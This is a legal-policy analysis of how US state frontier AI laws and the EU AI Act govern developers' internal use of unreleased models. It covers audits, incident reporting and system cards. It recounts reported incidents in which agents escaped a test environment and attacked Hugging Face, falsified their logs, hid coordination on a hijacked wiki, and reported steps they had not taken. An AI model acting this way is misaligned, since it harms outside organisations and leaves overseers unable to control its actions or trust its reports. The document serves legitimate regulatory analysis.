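Illinois has already enacted a milder form of the outside checking that California is considering. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and the audit covers how they manage in-house models. New York gives its regulator more control over what companies report about internal use, but it doesn't require an audit.

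Otherwise, both states copied SB 53 closely. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". They have the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk, and all require confidential summaries about internal use. New York and Illinois require critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, sooner than California does. As in California, developers don't need to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally.

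Illinois changed one definition slightly, by adding the word "researching." Giving outsiders access to a model does not count as deployment if the access is mainly for developing, evaluating or researching the model. A university laboratory could therefore study an in-house model for a year without triggering a transparency report. The addition would not cover a startup that used the model to prove a theorem, because the research has to be about the model.

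### Registering the developer

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois. SB 53 has no such requirement. Because the wording includes developing and operating, a company that trains a model in Chicago, or runs one there only for its own staff, must file a statement even if no customer gets access.

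Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the statement must give the company's names, its offices in the state, its main owners and three contacts. New York requires the same information. Neither law requires a list of frontier models, so a developer that already sells one model in the state can start using a secret one there without changing its filing. Both states publish the names of the companies that have filed, but this will add little to what the public knows about the best-known developers.

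Companies renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially. They also share the cost of administering the law. A company that operates without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. Both regulators can require further information in the statement, and could perhaps use this power to ask whether a company is using an unreleased model.

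### New York's framework and its regulator

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with rules close to California's SB 53, so descriptions of the Act from before spring 2026 are out of date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the Assembly's version of the amendment.

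California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" ten topics in its safety framework. New York lists the same topics but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This should rule out the least detailed descriptions of how a company manages risks from internal use. OpenAI's statement that its risk processes apply to in-house models "in some cases" might satisfy California's rule, but it would be hard to call it a detailed account of how the company handles the risk. New York still doesn't prescribe any test or safeguard, so a company could comply by describing a weak procedure in detail.

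The regulator's powers may matter more than the framework. New York assigns regulation to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. A company needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, while California requires no such agreement. Illinois's wording is unclear. The developer specifies the schedule, and a phrase about the agency's agreement may apply only to later updates.

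The New York State Senate text also allows the office to share the summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to New York's Attorney General, who can sue. California's Attorney General might therefore receive a summary from New York that Cal OES has no express power to share.

The office can also make rules, and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could probably require each summary to name the in-house models in use and the date staff began using them. The clause would be pointless if the office could never adopt the requirements it considers, though a company might object that the text says only "consider." California would need a new statute to get the same information.

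New York and Illinois both set higher penalties than California, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If each missing summary counts as one violation, a company that sent none for a year could owe $4 million in California and $10 million in each of the other two states, which is still a trivial sum for the largest developers.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

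Illinois requires audits of large frontier developers. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before the final votes, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that New York has no equivalent. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

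The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. METR calls this a procedural audit because the law doesn't direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a company's framework requires a team to test each new model for sabotage before staff get wide access, and a senior manager to approve the result. The auditor checks that the team ran the test and the manager approved the result. The company can still get a clean report if the test was too easy to reveal anything.

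Some promises would force the auditor to look at the model itself. If a company commits never to use a model that can evade its monitoring, checking whether it kept that commitment requires evidence of what the model can do. This gives companies a reason to promise to take particular steps rather than to achieve particular outcomes.

The audit covers internal use. Section 10 contains the framework topics on risk from internal use, review before extensive internal use, and the security of unreleased weights. It also contains the duty to send the state internal-use summaries, which METR's account of the audit omits. The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, and it would need the assessment behind a summary to judge whether the summary is fair. An auditor could therefore catch a company that left an inconvenient finding out of its summary. This would be much harder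 for Cal OES, which sees only the summary.

It is less certain how much outsiders will learn from the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy. The report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, but it need not name any model. A company could redact references to an unreleased model as a trade secret, provided it described the type of redaction as far as secrecy allowed. Even so, the published report may be the only public document under the three state laws in which an outsider reports on how the company manages a model it never releases.

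The Illinois General Assembly seems to have written its record-keeping rule with released models in mind. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", a period that is hard to apply to a model with no deployment date. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports might not appear until well into 2028 or later.

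### Variant B in California and New York

New York's entire law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Illinois has similar wording only in its section on disclosure statements, so its framework, summary and audit duties have no express territorial limit.

In variant B, the hypothetical company uses its new model from 1 February 2027 and never releases it. Suppose it also sells an older frontier model to customers in New York and Illinois, and at first only its Californian staff use the new one. The company must register in both states because of the older model. But New York's law doesn't apply to the new model, since nobody develops, deploys or operates it there.

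The reach of Illinois's law is harder to predict. Its framework and summary duties cover a large developer's "frontier models", which on its face includes a model used only in San Francisco. The company could argue that a state's statutes are usually presumed not to govern conduct elsewhere, and that the registration section, which is limited to companies active in Illinois, shows which companies legislators meant to regulate. Illinois could answer that the company is active there, and that legislators could have written the same limit into the other sections. Illinois has the better argument if the company sells models in the state, but a weak one if it does no business there. No court has ruled on the point.

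Suppose the company gives engineers in a New York office access on 1 June 2027, while the model keeps running on Californian servers. The phrase "in part" is broad, and an agent that edits files on computers in Manhattan is plausibly operating there. The company could argue that the model operates only where the computation happens, but winning that argument would help it little. If the engineers also help to adjust the model, the company is developing it partly in New York. If they use it to build the next model, that model also comes within the law's scope once its training passes the threshold.

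New York's limit depends on the model and not on each use of it, so once the model operates partly in New York, the company's summaries to the state should also cover its use in San Francisco.

| Duty in variant B | Only Californian staff use the new model | New York staff join on 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Needed for the older model | Must list the office, if it is new |
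| New York framework and internal-use summaries | Need not cover the new model | Must cover the new model |
| Illinois disclosure statement | Needed for the older model | No change |
| Illinois internal-use summaries | Probably cover the new model from 2027 | No change |
| Illinois framework and audit | Probably cover the new model from 1 January 2028 | No change |

The company can avoid New York's rules for the new model by not giving its New York staff access, much as it can delay or avoid the EU's rules by not giving its Dublin staff access. California's duties apply whether or not staff in those places can use the model.

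The Illinois audit would also come too late to check the company's most important decision, which is whether to let staff start using the model. Staff start using it eleven months before Illinois requires a framework, so an auditor in 2028 would probably examine only how the company manages that use. For the next in-house model, the audit would cover both the decision and the use.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

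As of early December 2026, California's law is in effect, but New York's and Illinois's are not yet. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws through the courts and Congress, but all three are still law.

The federal effort to challenge state AI laws in court began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued in December 2025. The order sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially pre-empting (overriding with federal law) state AI laws. The Justice Department now has an AI Litigation Task Force, but JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating it did not change any company's obligations. For those to change, the Commerce Department must first refer a state law to the task force, then the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law.

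The Justice Department has joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law, the only state AI law that the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The intervention appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by AI systems, and the administration objects that it would make models alter truthful output. That objection does not easily apply to laws that require companies to publish and follow their own safety procedures. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

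The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is broadly right, although an agency can pre-empt state law if Congress has authorized it to. Congress is a more serious threat to the state laws than the president or an agency.

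A bipartisan congressional draft in June 2026 would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its sponsors named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws they wanted to "federalize" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws.

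Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July. The bill would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

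A federal override would not necessarily weaken the rules for in-house models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "internal use" of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). None of the three state laws gives a regulator that power.

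Illinois will also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules require equivalent incident reporting and audits and address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. Those conditions don't mention internal-use summaries, so a company could try to stop sending the summaries to Illinois once the state had approved a federal substitute. New York would accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting, so companies would still have to send summaries there unless Congress overrode the requirement.

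## Incidents inside a developer and the duty to report them

An incident report is the quickest way for a regulator to learn that something has gone wrong with an in-house model, because state agencies may receive summaries about these models only once a quarter. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all require incident reports, but each sets a threshold of harm or danger, and much of what can go wrong inside a developer falls below it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company probably didn't have to report the incident to California, but it probably did have to report it to the EU, mainly because one of the models was already on sale.

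### Critical safety incidents in the state laws

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

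Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois define the term identically and that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm.

This leaves out some very serious events. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the hypothetical company's in-house model in March 2027. SB 53 does not require a report, because nobody has been hurt. If the thieves use the model in November and someone is injured, the duty arises, but the company may have no way to trace the injury to its model. Similarly, an agent that escaped the company's control could copy itself to outside servers and run there for a month without triggering a report, so long as it injured nobody. The duty to report a catastrophic risk that has materialised adds little, because the state would almost certainly learn of 50 deaths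 or a billion dollars in damage without a report.

Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss, and it applies only when all its conditions are met. A coding agent that hides a faulty change from its reviewers has deceived its developer, but the company need not report this unless the deception also shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The exception for evaluations is sensible in itself, because researchers often set traps to see whether a model will deceive them, and without the exception they might have to report the results of routine safety research.

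### Serious incidents in the EU Act

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

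The EU definition is broader than California's in most respects. It can cover property damage well below a billion dollars, and an indirect link to the harm is enough. But it lists only harms that have already happened, and it has no equivalent of California's clause on deception. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring and nothing further happened, the developer might have to report the incident in California but not in the EU.

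Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the first aim of that duty as an early warning system for regulators. If reporting on general-purpose models has the same aim, a definition of "serious incident" that requires serious harm is poorly suited to it.

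The Code of Practice partly makes up for this. Its signatories also track "near misses", a term the Act does not use. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that a company may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model after a near miss. The AI Office receives both the framework and the report, so it may eventually learn of the near miss, but no incident deadline applies.

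### The deadlines

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
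| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

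California's reporting periods start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The developer sends the 15-day report to Cal OES and the 24-hour warning to a suitable authority, such as the police. The duty applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold. Members of the public can also file reports. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

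The EU periods apply to companies that have signed the Code, and start when the company learns that its model was involved. Other providers need only meet the Act's standard of reporting "without undue delay". A signatory must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must explain the chain of events and its causes, so a regulator should learn much more from them than from the Californian form.

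The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a "serious incident" does not mention them. A company could therefore argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms in Article 3(49). That argument is sound under the Act, since a voluntary code cannot widen a statutory definition, but a signatory that relied on it after a serious cyberattack would have trouble showing that it was following the Code in good faith.

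### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had counted tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. Andrš notes that OpenAI later said its internal-only research model had played the largest role.

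METR investigated with OpenAI's permission and published its account in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that around 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

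Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. The first disclosure followed a review it began within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet, and the models entered real organisations' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

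OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that the company meant to be closed, whereas Anthropic had left its environment open by mistake. That difference is important for assessing the models, but it has little effect on the reporting duties, which depend mostly on the resulting harm.

### Whether OpenAI owed a report

OpenAI must have known by 21 July that its models were responsible, so the table counts the deadlines from that day. If it knew earlier, the deadlines would have been earlier too.

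| Law | Was a report due? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | Cal OES | 5 August, if due |
| New York | No, because the law was not yet in effect | The state's new frontier AI office | 24 July, if the law had applied |
| Illinois | No, because the law was not yet in effect | The state's regulator | 24 July, if the law had applied |
| EU | Probably, because of GPT-5.6 Sol | AI Office | 26 July under the Code's five-day limit |

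Jonathan Snow, Cal OES's deputy director for homeland security, answered no for California at a legislative hearing on 10 August. The agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

For three of the four kinds of incident, this is clearly right, since nobody was injured and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The clause on deception is harder to apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the models might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, but that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about faked logs provides much of that missing evidence. An agent that falsifies the record of its own actions is using a deceptive technique, and if OpenAI relied on those logs to supervise the agents, the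 technique subverted its monitoring.

SB 53's exception for evaluations does not settle the matter either, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, and as Arnold and Llerena observe, nothing suggests that it designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, therefore overstates the exception when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

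The remaining requirement is materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. A break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties. But hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together, and agents had falsified their logs, which is fairly good evidence that a much worse attack is likelier than people had thought. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for the increase. If the baseline is what the developer believed beforehand, a surprise this large could well count. If it is the danger that comparable models already posed, the incident may only have revealed an existing risk.

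OpenAI probably did not have to report, but this is less certain than Cal OES's answer suggests. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, when the agency may have known little about the logs.

Anthropic's four incidents are easier to classify because nobody appears to have been hurt and, if Anthropic is right that the models concealed nothing, the clause on deception does not apply. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so the results would have been the same there. Their shorter deadlines matter only if an incident meets that definition.

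The Hugging Face case also shows a circularity that Arnold and Llerena criticise. A company must know whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it has to report, but officials want incident reports largely to find out those things. Arnold and Llerena would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even without harm, and would keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. This seems right, because the form takes little effort to fill in.

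A report containing a date and a short, plain statement would not have shown Cal OES how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether there had been earlier warnings. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's August article *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

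### The European answer

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. This does not prove that the Act required a report. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company has good reason to report even when it is unsure whether it must.

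On the Act's wording alone, it is uncertain whether the break-in caused the kind of harm that counts. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure in the Act's sense. The Commission could argue that the break-in seriously harmed Hugging Face's property. If the models reached personal data, it could also cite EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the models had taken any customer or partner data. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, has a five-day category that fits much better, because the break-in was plainly a cyberattack.

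It is also unclear whether the duty applied to these models at all. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) likewise reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests.

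Their argument is strong for the research model, which OpenAI never released, but much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, according to the German broadcaster DW, and DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that Sol was a released product, available in Europe. Even if the test began before the launch, OpenAI was Sol's provider by the time it announced the link to Hugging Face, and a provider must report what it learns. OpenAI could reply that it never sold the tested version, which ran without the usual filters. But the Commission treats later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and switching off a filter changes a model less than retraining does.

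The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident individually. Treating such testing as market placement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines on internal processes, because a test of hacking skill is not essential to any service for customers and affects nobody's rights, at least until the model escapes. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI's European staff were also using the research model for their work.

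Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argued that the Act should not be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The principle is attractive, but an escape would not by itself put the model on the market.

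Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The law is hardest to apply to the research model, which had the broadest role in the attack. If OpenAI had tested only that model, and no one in Europe had been using it, the same attack would probably have created no duty to report.

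Whether Anthropic had to report its incidents depends on the same facts. If a Claude model involved was on sale in the EU when Anthropic discovered the break-in, the argument that it had to report within five days is about as strong as it is for Sol. If the model was not yet available there, Anthropic has the stronger argument that it had no such duty.

### Incidents without obvious harm

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much depends on which events a company considers reportable. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Independent researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the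 site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, said that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed the filing, and Hennis took the same view. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had filed on Hugging Face but not on the wiki, and that the Commission had confirmed there was no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv is probably right, because its account is later and distinguishes the three incidents. The earlier stories may have attached the Commission's remarks to the wrong incident.

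If so, OpenAI seems to read "serious incident" fairly narrowly, as Euractiv suggests. That reading is defensible for the wiki. Hennis finds that no part of the Act's definition clearly fits, since nobody died, no infrastructure stopped working, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is hard to call serious property damage. Yet outsiders learned something important from the wiki about how OpenAI's agents behave when nobody is watching. A regulator trying to anticipate the Hugging Face attack would have wanted to know about it in May.

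A lower threshold would not have been enough, because someone has to notice the incident first. Outside researchers found the wiki, and according to The Next Web, none of the monitoring in place had caught it. The Code suggests watching public forums as one way to monitor a model after release, which might have found the posts sooner. But a company has no deadline for reporting an incident it hasn't discovered, so weak monitoring can postpone the duty to report. The exact date of discovery matters a great deal, and outsiders rarely learn it. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company spoke publicly.

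### The AI Office's inquiries

The AI Office began using its new enforcement powers in August 2026 by sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. MLex describes the requests as the office's first regulatory move under the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

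OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin wrote in October, citing Euronews. The Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, though the decision might slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission's official position was that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

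The Commission could investigate a failure of risk assessment instead of late or missing incident reports. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as such a failure during internal research. This is probably the Commission's better approach, because the duty to assess risk applies even if no one was harmed, so the Commission could avoid arguing about what makes an incident "serious". It would still have to show that the model was on the market.

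The Commission again has the most to examine in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the Code, OpenAI had to complete a full risk assessment before launching the model in July, and it had noticed irregular activity among its agents in May. The Commission could ask whether the assessment took that activity into account. OpenAI might answer that the activity involved other models, or that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before August 2026. The second objection has some force, because the duties applied in July but the power to impose fines did not yet. But it would not protect OpenAI from a finding about any failure that continued after 2 August.

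## System cards and the habit of publishing at launch

Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to officials, so the public learns about a particular model mainly from its system card, a report in which the developer describes what the model can do, how it tested the model and which safeguards it added. Developers usually publish the card on the day they launch the model, when staff may already have been using it for months.

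### What a card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. It starts with the training data and the decision not to make the model generally available. Anthropic then reports tests of whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, automate AI research or carry out cyberattacks. The longest part, about 90 pages, assesses the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends. The remaining sections cover the model's possible welfare, its benchmark scores and staff members' impressions of it.

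Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results describe the final snapshot, the version produced at the end of training. This is useful to customers, who will use that version. The results are less helpful for understanding internal deployment, because staff used earlier snapshots for much of the period before launch. Anthropic describes some of those snapshots in the alignment section.

Cards also leave things out, and one describes some of its own omissions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes an experiment in which an older model, Mythos 5, compared a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Staff told Mythos 5 that they didn't want to publish competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims they could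 not yet support. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but listed several omissions, including two observations that staff had internally grouped with an incident in the card. Anthropic replied that it needed outside parties' approval to describe them. A model made by the same company is a weak auditor, but readers would not otherwise have known about those observations.

### How cards came to accompany launches

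The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in 2019. They wanted developers to publish a short document with each trained model, stating the model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. Like a product label, the document was most useful to someone about to use the model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was much longer and focused more on danger. OpenAI described what outside experts had got early versions of the model to do, such as help with dangerous chemistry, and how far later training had reduced the problem. The word "system" reflects the card's wider scope, since a model on sale comes with filters, usage rules and monitoring that also affect its safety.

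DeepMind included a model card in its 2021 paper on Gopher, a language model it never released, because laboratories then mostly published when they had a research result. Once the models were products, launch became the natural time to publish. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases. California's SB 53 has since turned a version of that promise into law. The timing is also practical, because a launch forces a company to settle on one version of the model to describe.

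### Cards, transparency reports and model reports

| Document | Required by | Occasion | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Company policy or custom | Usually the launch | The public |
| Transparency report | SB 53 | Giving a third party access | The public |
| Safety and Security Model Report | The EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Placing the model on the EU market | The AI Office |

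A system card can serve as the transparency report if it includes everything SB 53 requires. According to the law firm Goodwin, the requirements include mundane items such as a way for users to contact the developer and the languages the model supports. A developer could probably meet the statute in a few pages, far fewer than in the cards Anthropic publishes.

The EU model report and a system card both cover evaluations, but the report is the only one of these documents that must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The public has no right to see the report, even though it contains the most information about internal deployment.

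### How long the public waits

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). Pistillo takes the figure of six months in-house from OpenAI's system card. In the table, "unknown" means that the developer does not appear to have published the date.

| Model | Internal use began | Launch | Card | Wait from first internal use to card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
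| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About six months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | 25 March 2025, as an experimental release | Mid-April 2025 | Unknown, but at least about three weeks |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to partners only | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |
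| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Unknown |

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives the date for Fable 5 and refers readers to the system card. The date for Fable 5.1 comes from its card, since Anthropic publishes a card with each release.

Only one of the six models has an exact start date, which Anthropic volunteered while describing a new review process. Without the other dates, outsiders cannot tell whether in-house periods are getting longer, or whether a company ran the tests in its system card before or after its staff began relying on the model. The two known in-house periods lasted six months and, three years later, six weeks, but they are poor evidence of a trend because they come from different companies and one ended in a restricted release.

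Launch announcements sometimes contain hints of internal use before release. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, Anthropic says that during "prerelease testing" the model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Although Anthropic calls this testing, it was internal deployment under the definition that Kwon and Casper use, because moving a company's software from one platform to another is real work.

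Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception in the table because its card came after the launch. Google called the March release experimental and said that a card would follow. OpenAI did something similar in 2024, launching GPT-4o in May and publishing the card in August. The promise to the White House had no deadline, so a late card did not clearly break it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a developer that offers a new frontier model to the public as an "experiment" to publish its transparency report by the first day, unless it can show that the main purpose of the access is to evaluate the model. That would be difficult to show if people could use the model for any purpose.

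### What cards say about in-house use

The Mythos Preview card gives the fullest account of an internal deployment among these models. For earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as the evaluations it ran during training looked satisfactory. Mythos Preview had improved so much during training that the company added a 24-hour review before wider internal use. During the review, only a small group had access, and nobody could run the model in agentic tools such as Claude Code, which would have let it act on the company's systems.

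Anthropic ran about a dozen lines of testing in parallel. One replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents to see how the new model would respond. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. The reviewers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. They also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out.

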